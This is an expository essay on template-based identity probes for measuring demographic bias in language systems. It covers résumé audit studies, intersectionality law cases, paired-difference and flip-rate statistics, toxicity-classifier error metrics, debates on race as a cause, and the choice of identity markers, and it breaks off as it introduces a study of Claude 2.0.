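# Template-based identity probes in fairness testing and the limits of single-attribute markers

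## What an identity probe is and where the method comes from

An identity probe tests an AI system for bias by changing only the words in a prompt that indicate who a person is and comparing the outputs. For example, a tester might compare the outputs for "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and "The conversation with my dad was heartbreaking". Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, collected scores for sentences like these from programs that estimate the strength of an emotion on a scale from 0 to 1. If a program gives the "mom" sentence a higher score for sadness, the tester concludes that the changed word caused the difference, because nothing else in the input changed. That conclusion applies only to one program and one pair of sentences. Establishing how the program treats women and men requires many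 more sentences, and whether it causes harm depends on what people do with the scores.

A template is a fixed sentence with a gap, called a slot, as in "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking". An identity marker is the noun, name, pronoun or other cue that fills the slot and indicates who the person is. Two prompts from the same template that differ only in the marker form a counterfactual pair. "My mom" is a single-attribute marker because it specifies the person's gender but not their race, religion or disability. A first name such as Lakisha suggests both race and gender to many American readers, so it marks two attributes even when the tester cares about only one.

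### From employer audits to language models

The method comes from research on hiring. Surveys can show that Black workers in the United States earn less than white workers with similar recorded skills, but employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, and those might explain the gap. Audit studies try to rule this out by sending matched pairs of people, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. In their 2004 field experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan reviewed the weaknesses of this design. Researchers match the two applicants on height, dialect and dress and train them for days, but two people never match completely. The applicants also know the purpose of the study and may act on it. Each pair is expensive, so studies use few of them, and a single mismatched pair can drive the result.

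A correspondence test sends written applications instead of people, an approach that earlier researchers had used mostly in Britain. Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They usually sent each employer four fictitious résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one résumé from each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, asked 30 people in Chicago about each one, and dropped any name that did not reliably suggest the expected race.

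Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, or about one callback for every 10 applications compared with one for every 15. In the experiment's estimates, a white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of work experience did. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

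Individual employers varied a good deal around that average. About 88% treated the two groups equally, usually by calling back none of the applicants, while 8.4% favoured the white names and 3.5% favoured the Black names.

Because the names also signalled gender, the experiment contains several cells, a cell being one combination of attribute values, such as Black women.

| Résumés | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, Black names | Gap in points |
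|---|---|---|---|
| Women, administrative jobs | 10.46% | 6.55% | 3.91 |
| Women, sales jobs | 8.37% | 6.83% | 1.54 |
| Men, nearly all sales jobs | 8.87% | 5.83% | 3.04 |

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent men's names almost only to sales employers, so men and women can be compared fairly only within sales. There, the racial gap in callback rates was about twice as large among men as among women. But each group had only some 500 to 575 résumés, and the difference between the two gaps, 1.5 percentage points, has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points. The experiment therefore shows that a Black-sounding name reduces callbacks, but not whether the reduction in sales differs between Black women and Black men.

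The researchers acknowledged that they had randomised names, and that some employers may not have noticed a name or connected it with a race. Many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names, and the results may not apply to them. The outcome measure was also crude, because the study recorded callbacks rather than hiring or wages.

A tester can give a program both members of a counterfactual pair in separate runs and compare the two outputs directly. The résumé experiment had to compare averages over different résumés, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice.

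Researchers on language technology took up the idea around 2018. Dixon and colleagues filled templates with identity terms to test classifiers of toxic comments. For sentiment analysis, Kiritchenko and Mohammad built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which contains 8,640 English sentences made from eleven templates. Each template has a slot for a person, filled with one of 40 first names, ten for each combination of Black or white and female or male, or one of 20 gendered phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son". Seven of the templates also have a slot for an emotion word. A public competition used the corpus as a second test set, and the organisers told the teams its purpose only after they had submitted their results. Of 219 submissions, 167 gave consistently higher scores to one gender and 186 to one race. When rating how positive a text is, 29 of 36 submissions scored sentences with white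 names higher. The average differences were small, at most 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, but single pairs differed by as much as 0.34.

Each name in the corpus signals both race and gender, but the scoring compares one attribute at a time. For race, Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged over women's and men's names. For gender, they averaged over Black and white names, but those averages supplied only one of every eleven score pairs. The other ten came from phrases that don't indicate race. If a program gave lower scores only to the names of Black women, the effect would appear at half its size in the race comparison and nearly vanish from the gender comparison. The corpus also never states race in words. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the corpus with a sentence that begins "I am a Black woman", which none of its eleven templates can produce.

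WinoBias, another test set from 2018, applies the idea to coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Zhang and colleagues give the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", paired with the same sentence ending in "him". In both versions, the grammar shows that the pronoun refers to the doctor. If a program links "him" to the doctor but "her" to the nurse, a stereotype about occupations has overridden the grammar. Bansal (2022) recounts in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* that the sentences cover 40 occupations and come in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions. The WinoBias team considerably reduced the gap in performance between the two versions by adding a gender-swapped copy of the training data.

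Templates are appealing for all this work because they let the tester control exactly which words vary. The drawback, as Zhang and colleagues note, is that predefined sentences are less varied than the language people actually use.

### Intersectionality and DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

WinoBias varies only gender. Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) criticized this one-attribute approach in American discrimination law, which she called a "single-axis framework", long before it was applied to software. Courts based their idea of race discrimination on the experience of Black men and their idea of sex discrimination on that of white women, so claims by Black women fitted neither. Intersectionality is her term for the way race and sex combine in such cases.

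Her first example is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. Five Black women sued the company and the autoworkers' union over a seniority rule that laid off the newest workers first. They argued that the rule carried earlier discrimination forward because the company had hardly employed Black women before 1970, so almost none could have built up seniority. The figures come from the appeal ruling, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the St. Louis plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 a recession cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman in production lost her job, though the janitor kept hers.

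In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, the trial judge, Wangelin (1976), would not hear a claim on behalf of Black women as a distinct group. The plaintiffs could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He found no sign that Congress had meant to protect Black women as a separate class, and he worried about creating new classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". He assessed the sex discrimination claim by looking at women as a whole. Because General Motors had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, he saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority rule to perpetuate. He accepted that the race discrimination claims were viable but wanted to merge them with a pending suit about the treatment of Black workers in general. The plaintiffs replied that a merger would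 defeat the purpose of their case.

The count of women did not separate them by race. Some had worked before 1970 in the cushion room, where the plant made car seats, and none of those women was Black. A count of Black workers would have had the same problem, because all of them could have been men. Neither count would show the number of Black women, the only figure relevant to the complaint.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims under the Act's employment provisions on other grounds, because the Supreme Court had just held that a neutral seniority system remains lawful even if it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act. The appeals court distanced itself from part of the trial judge's reasoning and sent the race claim back. Crenshaw also notes that other courts accepted that the law protects Black women, so the trial ruling illustrates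 a way of reasoning that was never the uniform rule.

A second case in Crenshaw's article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, is even more relevant to single-attribute markers. The court would not let Moore represent all women at the company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. Crenshaw answered that leaving race out does not make a claim "against females" more inclusive, since it may describe white women without saying so. Similarly, "the woman" in a test prompt seems to cover all women, but the result may not hold for a prompt that says "the Black woman".

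The court also limited Moore to statistics about Black women, since she could not represent white women or Black men, and the company had too few Black women to establish a pattern. The court calculated that promoting two Black women to supervisor would have closed the shortfall.

Current definitions of fairness can repeat the trial judge's comparison in mathematical form. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define group fairness as the condition

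|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

for every pair of groups G and G′ on the tester's list. M is an outcome measure, such as the share of applicants who receive a callback, and ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. If the list holds only women, men, Black people and white people, a system can meet the condition for all of them and still treat Black women much worse than anyone else. Gallegos and colleagues call the definition "somewhat weak" for this reason.

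In fairness testing, an intersectional bias is a bias against a combination of identities that the effects of each identity alone do not predict. This definition is narrower than Crenshaw's concern. She argued that adding Black women to an existing analysis would not be enough, because white women's and Black men's experiences had already shaped the analysis itself. A tester who adds a row for Black women to a table of scores can detect intersectional bias in the statistical sense, but does not address her broader objection.

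### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

Probes also differ in the kind of harm they can reveal. In an allocational harm, a group loses out on something of value, such as a job, a loan or a place in a queue. In a representational harm, a system describes or treats a group in a way that demeans it, stereotypes it or leaves it out. Gallegos and colleagues class direct and indirect discrimination as allocational harms. Their list of representational harms includes stereotyping, misrepresentation, derogatory language, exclusionary norms and worse performance for some groups than for others.

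The résumé experiment measured allocation, since a callback is something an applicant wants and may not get. The Equity Evaluation Corpus and WinoBias measure representation. A program that rates a sentence about Latoya as angrier than the same sentence about Amanda does not directly deny anyone a job, but one kind of harm can lead to the other. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the example of a customer-support system that uses emotion scores to order calls and puts an angry man ahead of an equally angry woman. They left open whether an average difference of 0.03 would change the order, which depends on how the system uses the score.

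## Deciding what the comparison measures and scoring it

Kiritchenko and Mohammad could detect average differences of 0.03 or less because their corpus paired sentences about women with otherwise identical sentences about men. In ordinary text, a difference that small would be very hard to find because some sentences are much sadder or angrier than others, and writers mention women and men in different situations.

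Fixed wording rules out several explanations for a gap in ratings. Suppose a program rates job applications, and real applications from women receive lower ratings on average than those from men. The women may have had less experience, applied for different jobs or written in a different style. If a tester puts "a woman" and "a man" into the same template, the experience, the job and the style stay the same, so they cannot explain a gap. The remaining explanation is the marker and whatever the program associates with it.

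### The paired difference

Let f(t, a) be the score that a program gives to template t with marker a in the slot. The paired difference for a counterfactual pair is

D = f(t, a) − f(t, b)

Each template serves as its own control. A template that describes a weak applicant lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that effect. Researchers who study people rarely have this option. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) explains that a standard theory of causal inference defines an effect as the difference between two outcomes for the same person or organisation under two different treatments. Only one of those outcomes ever happens, which statisticians call the "fundamental problem of causal inference". An identity probe avoids this problem because the program can run on both prompts.

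With n templates, the tester averages the differences to get the mean gap, D̄. Its standard error is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of D, a measure of how much the difference varies from template to template. The standard error estimates how far the mean gap would typically move if the tester used another set of similar templates. It depends on how closely the two scores in a pair follow each other. If scores have the same standard deviation σ for both markers, and r is the correlation within pairs, then

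s² = 2σ²(1 − r)

With 50 templates, a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the differences is 2 × 225 × 0.1 = 45, so s is about 6.7 points and the standard error is 6.7 / √50, or about 0.95 points. If the tester had instead used 50 prompts about women and 50 unrelated prompts about men, the standard error of the gap between the two averages would be √(225/50 + 225/50), or 3.0 points.

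If the observed gap is 3 points, the paired test gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 4.9 points. The unpaired test gives an interval from about −3 to 9, which is compatible with no gap or a gap in the other direction. The unpaired test would need 500 prompts for each marker, instead of 50, to match the paired test's precision. The paired test's extra precision comes entirely from the correlation between paired scores. At a correlation of 0.5, its standard error would be 2.1 points, and at zero it would be 3.0, the same as for the unpaired test.

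The n in the formula is the number of templates, not sentences. A tester who puts ten women's names and ten men's names into 50 templates can form at least 500 pairs, but pairs from the same template share its peculiarities. Averaging within each template and calculating the standard error from the 50 averages avoids treating those pairs as independent evidence. The calculation also assumes that the templates are a random sample of the prompts the tester cares about. If one person wrote all 50 in one sitting, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula indicates.

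### Mean gaps and flip rates

The mean gap preserves the direction of a difference, and dividing it by its standard error gives the statistic for the paired t-test that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used. The mean gap's weakness is that differences in opposite directions cancel out.

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) found a real case in which gaps in opposite directions largely cancelled out. They tested a language model on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or leaves the matter open. For example, the first sentence might say that an accountant bought a car, and the second that a woman bought a car. The right answer is always "neutral", because the first sentence gives no information about gender. With the original template, the model answered "neutral" less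 often for female words than for male words, by 11.4 percentage points. When the researchers put the sentences into the passive voice, it answered "neutral" more often for female words, by 17.5 points. Over all their rewordings, the mean gap was only 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 17.1. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that gender hardly mattered. A tester can guard against this by publishing the spread of D along with its mean, or the gap for each template.

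Many systems end in a decision, such as rejecting an applicant or removing a comment. The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the decision changes:

flip rate = (pairs with different decisions) / (all pairs)

Flips in opposite directions do not cancel out in the flip rate, so it detects some differences that the mean gap misses. The flip rate also depends on the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. A TensorFlow tutorial that uses flip rates to check a toxicity classifier gives the example of "I am a lesbian", which scored 0.51 for toxicity, and "I am a man", which scored 0.2. This pair counts as a flip with a cut-off of 0.5 but not with a cut-off of 0.6, although the scores are the same. The sentences differ in both gender and sexual orientation, so the pair cannot show which difference raised the score.

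Four imaginary programs illustrate how the scores can disagree. Each program decides on 100 pairs of applications, approving those that score above a cut-off.

| Behaviour of the program | Mean gap (a − b) | Flip rate | Difference in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores marker a 3 points lower in every pair, never near the cut-off | −3 points | 0% | 0 |
| Scores marker a 20 points lower in half the pairs and 20 higher in the rest, with five flips each way | 0 | 10% | 0 |
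| Scores marker a 20 points lower in ten pairs near the cut-off, which all flip, and equally elsewhere | −2 points | 10% | −10 percentage points |
| Ignores the marker but rejects each application at random with a probability of 10% | About 0 | About 18% | About 0 |

The first program has a flip rate of zero, but if an employer used its scores to rank applicants, the consistent 3-point penalty would still harm people with marker a by changing who ranks highest. The second and third have the same flip rate, but only the third puts one group at a disadvantage overall. The tester can distinguish them by counting flips in each direction. If the marker did not affect the direction, a split of ten to none would occur by chance about once in 500 tests.

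If a program favours white women over Black women and Black men over white men, the racial gap in approval rates could be zero when averaged over women and men. Detecting this pattern requires an interaction contrast, which compares the racial gap among women with the racial gap among men.

### Error rates in a toxicity classifier

Mean gaps and flip rates compare two outputs but do not measure whether either is correct. When the tester knows the correct answer, comparing error rates can show which group the model makes more mistakes on.

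Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) developed such a test in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on a classifier to spot toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful remarks likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its training data consisted of 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

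The researchers traced the problem to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and "queer" in 0.3% and 0.06%. The figures for "black" were much closer, at 0.7% and 0.6%. The data had so few harmless examples of some words that the classifier learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues inserted 51 identity terms into toxic and non-toxic templates. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is non-toxic whatever term fills the gap, and "___ people are gross and universally terrible" is toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term i, they calculated the false-positive rate, FPR_i, which is the share of non-toxic sentences with that term that the classifier wrongly labelled toxic. They then compared it with the rate for the whole test set, FPR, and added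 up the differences:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR_i|

The false positive equality difference (FPED) is zero if the classifier has the same false positive rate for every term. FNED is the matching sum for false negatives, which are toxic sentences that the classifier fails to flag.

The team tried to correct the imbalance in the training data by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were non-toxic. They chose passages containing the identity terms that appeared most disproportionately in toxic comments. The team balanced the data separately at each length because short comments were more often toxic. As a control, they trained another version of the model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead. They trained each version ten times.

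| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Balanced passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPED | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| FNED | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Average AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. It hardly changed, so the classifier became less biased without becoming worse at separating toxic from non-toxic comments. Adding random passages did not help, which suggests that the improvement came from the balancing rather than the extra text.

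The published FPED totals probably combine all ten training runs, because a single classifier could not score above about 25.5 with 51 equally common terms. If so, the original classifier scored about 7.4 per run, and a typical term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points. Balancing reduced that difference to about 10 points. Seshadri and colleagues obtained an FPED of 7.69 with a different model and a later set of the templates, which fits this reading.

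A sum over all terms also doesn't show which terms account for it. Suppose a test covers 50 terms and the total is 1.0. Half the terms might be 2 percentage points above the overall rate and half 2 points below, which few people would notice. Or one term might be 50 points above and the other 49 about 1 point below, so that the classifier removes most harmless comments about a single group. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem by also plotting the rate for each term.

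Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, changed the formula to keep this information. For each group, they report

gap_i = FPR_i − (average of the groups' FPRs)

The measure keeps each gap separate and retains its sign. Each group counts equally in the average, even if the test has more sentences about some groups than others. The researchers applied the measure to programs that sort sentences into negative, neutral and positive. If a program wrongly labels a group's sentences negative more often than average, and wrongly labels them positive less often than average, both gaps indicate unfavourable treatment of the group. The sign was essential to their main result, an unexpectedly unfavourable treatment of sentences that describe someone as white.

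Measuring gaps from the average can make a program seem to favour some groups when it is only treating another group worse. If five groups have a false-positive rate of 10% and a sixth has a rate of 22%, the average is 12%, so the sixth group has a gap of +10 points and the others have gaps of −2. Publishing the rates with the gaps prevents this misreading.

All these error rates, like the flip rate, depend on a cut-off. Dixon and colleagues noted that many users of toxicity scores only sort comments by score, so they proposed a version of AUC, which needs no cut-off. To show how ordinary AUC can fail, they imagined a classifier that gave higher scores to every comment containing the word "short", toxic or not. Among comments about short people, toxic comments still scored above non-toxic ones, so the AUC was 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". When the researchers combined the three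 sets, the AUC fell to 0.79 because harmless comments about short people scored above toxic comments about others. Their "pinned AUC" therefore mixes the comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole set. It was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two. Borkan (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, introduced further measures that need no cut-off.

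The choice among these scores should depend on how people will use the system. Dixon and colleagues describe three websites with the same biased classifier. The first deletes every comment that scores above a cut-off, which makes it harder for people there to discuss gay life. The second sends high-scoring comments to moderators first, so harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner. The third reviews comments in batches and publishes each batch together, so the bias may have no effect on the writers. A false-positive-rate gap at the site's own cut-off suits the first website, and a measure based on ranking suits the second.

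### Random variation between runs

The fourth imaginary program in the table above has a flip rate of 18% with no bias. Language models are a little like this program when users let them choose words partly at random, because the same prompt can then produce different answers. If a model approves an application with probability p whichever marker it contains, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. A tester can measure this baseline by running each prompt twice with the same marker. Only flips beyond the baseline can count as an effect of the marker.

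Random variation also inflates FPED, because FPED adds absolute differences, which cannot cancel out. If 50 terms all have a true false-positive rate of 10%, and a test estimates each rate from 100 independent sentences, chance alone would produce an FPED of about 1.2. A test with more terms or fewer sentences per term will tend to produce a higher total, so totals from different tests are hard to compare.

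Random variation averages out in a mean gap but reduces its precision. In the example with 50 templates, the differences had a variance of 45. If a single score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, the two scores in a pair contribute 2 × 16 = 32 of that variance. Running every prompt five times and averaging the scores cuts this contribution to 6.4, and the standard error falls from 0.95 to about 0.62 points. More runs would help less and less, because the remaining variance of 13 comes from real differences between templates.

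Training also introduces variation because it involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two copies of a model trained on the same data can differ. Kohankhaki and colleagues trained each of their classifiers five times with different random settings and calculated confidence intervals from the results. In a separate experiment, they prompted language models with the same sentences and collected five answers to each. Repeated training provides evidence about a method of building classifiers, but a company evaluating a model it has already deployed needs repeated answers from that model.

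### Whether race or sex can change on its own

A well-scored probe measures how a system's output changes when a word in its input changes. People usually want to draw a conclusion about race or sex from that measurement, but some scholars doubt that it supports one.

American courts have sometimes described discrimination in terms similar to a counterfactual pair. One example is *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl cites, according to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019). The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) gives the philosophical version of this question, which is how someone would have fared if their race "and only their race" had been different.

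The legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this standard in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and shopkeepers and bankers give him things for free. Kohler-Hausmann starts from the view that slavery, segregation and other practices created race as a social category, and that race affects how people interpret nearly everything about a person. If so, nobody can change a person's race and keep everything else about them the same.

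Kohler-Hausmann extends the argument to applications on paper. Suppose a researcher gives a Black applicant and a white applicant the same high school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left large differences in average quality between schools in Black and white neighbourhoods, so an employer may read the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Naming a mostly white school for both might lead the employer to make other assumptions about the Black applicant. Integrated schools might be rare in that city, and test scores partly reflect the same unequal surroundings. She concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present the credential.

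*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes the same objection to causal models of sex discrimination. Its main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places. Pearl's diagram has arrows from sex to choice of department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. The analyst isolates the direct effect by holding the department fixed, which requires modularity, the assumption that one link in the diagram can change without changing the others.

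Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails for social categories, using religion as an example. Attending Mass and accepting the authority of the Pope are part of what being Catholic is, rather than effects of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown stone. An individual Catholic may never go to Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. Likewise, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. A model that removes this association and leaves sex otherwise unchanged describes a world we know little about.

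They also make a moral argument. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but rejecting women is a more serious wrong because sex affects people's prospects in many parts of life. If an experiment could remove those social meanings and leave only a physical trait, it would also remove the reason for calling the result discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's 2024 article comes closest to describing what an identity probe does. Many researchers accept that they cannot change a person's race and say they study the effect of *perceiving* it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what that perception includes. Studies have found that distinctively Black names lead people to form beliefs about income and criminal records, so a researcher who controls for income may remove part of the effect they set out to measure.

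Suppose a template asks a language model whether to approve a loan for "a Black applicant" or "a white applicant" and leaves out income. Some of the gap in approvals may arise because the model associates race with income, so the gap may shrink if the template states an income of $60,000. The first version measures everything the model infers from the marker, and the second measures what is left once income is given. Neither version is correct in general. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2024), in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*, note that researchers are often interested in whether racial discrimination persists beyond discrimination on nonracial attributes, which is the question the second version addresses.

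### Measuring the effect of a cue

Sen and Wasow gave a more modest account of these experiments before Kohler-Hausmann's article. Their 2016 paper, *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, responds to the older claim that race cannot be a cause because no one can assign it. They propose treating race as a bundle of separate elements, some of which a researcher can change. One of their two designs measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, and the other examines differences within a racial group in an element that can change. Kohler-Hausmann quotes them as preferring to call the cue a "signal" rather than a "perception", because a researcher controls what people see but not how they interpret it. In 2025 lecture slides with the same title, Wasow and Sen call the approach a "partial solution".

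Kohler-Hausmann objects that treating race as a bundle still assumes its elements are modular. If race has its effects because of how those elements fit together, removing one changes the others. This is a serious problem for measuring the elements' effects one by one and adding them up to get the effect of race. It matters much less for a claim about one cue in one setting, because that claim doesn't require the cue to have the same effect anywhere else.

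The philosopher Weinberger (2023) defends cue experiments on different grounds in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. The name on a résumé matters to the employer only as a signal of the applicant's race. The experimenter assigns the name at random, which breaks its link to any real person, but the employer doesn't know this and reads the name as usual. The experiment can therefore test for racial discrimination without changing anybody's race, provided that the names differ only in what they signal about race. Weinberger considers this compatible with the view that race is a social category. He also accepts that social and moral considerations help determine whether a cue counts as a signal of race.

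Weinberger and Kohler-Hausmann both accept that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination, and Kohler-Hausmann's 2024 article with Hu states that empirical tests of discrimination are possible if researchers make their assumptions explicit. They disagree about why the evidence counts. Weinberger holds that it counts because the cue carries information about race and changes the outcome, while Kohler-Hausmann's reason is that most people agree applicants with these credentials ought to receive the same treatment whatever their race.

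The comparison shows only that, in these templates, replacing marker b with marker a changed this program's output by D̄ on average. This claim is secure for software because the prompt is the whole input and the tester can check that only the marker changed. D̄ includes the effects of whatever the program infers from the marker, such as income or schooling if the template leaves those out. It doesn't include the effects of race or sex on a real applicant's qualifications before they applied, because the template gives both applicants the same qualifications.

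Calling the gap a bias requires a further judgement about what the two people are owed. Kohler-Hausmann imagines sending a man and a woman to job interviews in identical skirts. If the man gets fewer offers, whether readers call that bias will depend on what they think employers are entitled to expect people to wear. A template that mentions a skirt would raise the same question about a program, and a more precise estimate of D̄ would not answer it. The tester has to explain why both versions of the prompt should receive the same response.

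## Choosing how the prompt signals identity

The paired difference measures the effect of the words in the slot, so a tester studying race or gender must choose words to represent it. A hiring prompt could indicate an applicant's identity in at least five ways.

| Marker | Example | What it indicates | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit term | "The applicant is a Black woman" | Whatever the tester writes | Draws attention to identity |
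| Pronoun | "her references" | Gender | Sometimes the grammar of the sentence |
| Name | "Lakisha" | Usually gender and ethnicity | Hints about class and age |
| Affiliation | "Treasurer, Black Nurses' Association" | Probable membership of a group | Experience, interests, perhaps politics |
| Dialect | A cover letter in African American English | The writer's probable background | Much of the wording |

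### Explicit terms and pronouns

Explicit terms give the tester the most control. A model is unlikely to mistake the race or gender of "a Black woman", and the tester can change the phrase to "a Black person" or "a woman" to mark only one attribute. Explicit terms can also mark identities that names and pronouns rarely convey, such as disability.

Stating an applicant's race makes the prompt less realistic, because few cover letters do so, and it gives race unusual emphasis. Developers train chat models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, and a racial label is the clearest cue for that trained behavior. Even if a test finds no gap between racial groups, the model may treat them equally only when the prompt states their race.

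A label can also change a model's internal representations without changing its answer. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) studied prompts that state a user's demographics and found no significant difference in the reading level of the answers by race or gender. But scores for the user's perceived expertise, calculated from the models' internal representations, did differ. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they were higher for white and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Such a difference harms nobody while the answers stay the same, but it could matter in a task where the model relies on its estimate of the user's expertise.

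Pronouns are less conspicuous because almost any text about a person contains them, so a model is probably less likely to treat one as a sign of a bias test. They mark gender without marking race, which makes them one of the few natural single-attribute markers. However, swapping pronouns can change more than gender. *WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) re-examined Winogender Schemas, a set of 120 coreference templates that compares "he", "she" and singular "they". In 17% of the templates, "they" needs a different verb form ("he was", "they were"). "They" can also refer to several people, which makes some sentences ambiguous.

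The original set also treated "he", "him" and "his" as interchangeable, although 89 templates used the "he" form and only 4 used the "him" form. Gautam and colleagues wrote a new set with 120 templates for each form. On these, one model, FLAN-T5-xl, linked the pronoun to the right person 94.3% of the time for forms like "he", 89.3% for forms like "his" and 81.9% for forms like "him". The researchers suspect that word frequency is part of the reason, since "him" appears about half as often as "he" or "his" in large training collections. The measured bias also varied between forms of the same pronoun. Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", a template that compares "her" with "him" may pick up a difference in word frequency as well as in gender.

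### What a name carries besides race

Names look natural in a prompt and appear in the résumés a screener processes in real use, which is why testers have relied on them since the employer audits. But a first name usually signals gender as well as ethnicity, so a tester who wants to vary race alone has to compare women's names with women's names and men's with men's.

Names also suggest social class. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis asked Americans which race they associated with various names. They were less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers commonly chose it, as with Jalen and Nia, than if less educated Black mothers did, as with DaShawn and Tanisha. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped names that did not reliably suggest the expected race, which makes the racial signal stronger. But Gaddis's finding suggests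 that the remaining Black names will also tend to signal a poorer background, so some of the measured gap may be a reaction to class.

Names also signal age, because they go in and out of fashion. To many American readers, Dorothy sounds older than Madison. If a tester's list of white names is more old-fashioned than the list of Black names, the groups will differ in implied age as well as race.

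How often a name appears in a language model's training data may affect how the model handles it, whatever group the name suggests. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* describes earlier research on matching résumés to jobs with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. In that research, the selection of résumés depended partly on how often the names appeared in a body of text. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues survey the wider problems with inferring people's identities from their names, including measurement errors and ethical concerns.

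A name also gives a weaker signal than a label. Suppose a model takes a proportion q₁ of the "Black" names on a list to belong to Black people, and wrongly takes a proportion q₂ of the "white" names to do so. If its scores depend only on the race it infers, then

gap with names = (q₁ − q₂) × gap with labels

If q₁ is 0.8, q₂ is 0.1 and the gap with labels is 5 points, the gap with names will be 3.5 points. The model is equally biased in both tests, but names convey race less reliably than labels do. A tester can estimate q₁ and q₂ by asking the same model, in separate runs, to guess the race associated with each name.

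Using many names per group helps with the other problems, provided that the tester bases the sample size on the number of names rather than the number of templates. With one name per group, a gap in scores is evidence only about those two names, however many templates the tester uses. With 20 per group, the tester can see how much scores vary among names within a group and whether one or two unusual names explain the gap.

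### Labels and names in the same decisions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) compared labels with names across a wide range of decisions. They worked at Anthropic and tested its model Claude 2.0, which later models have replaced.

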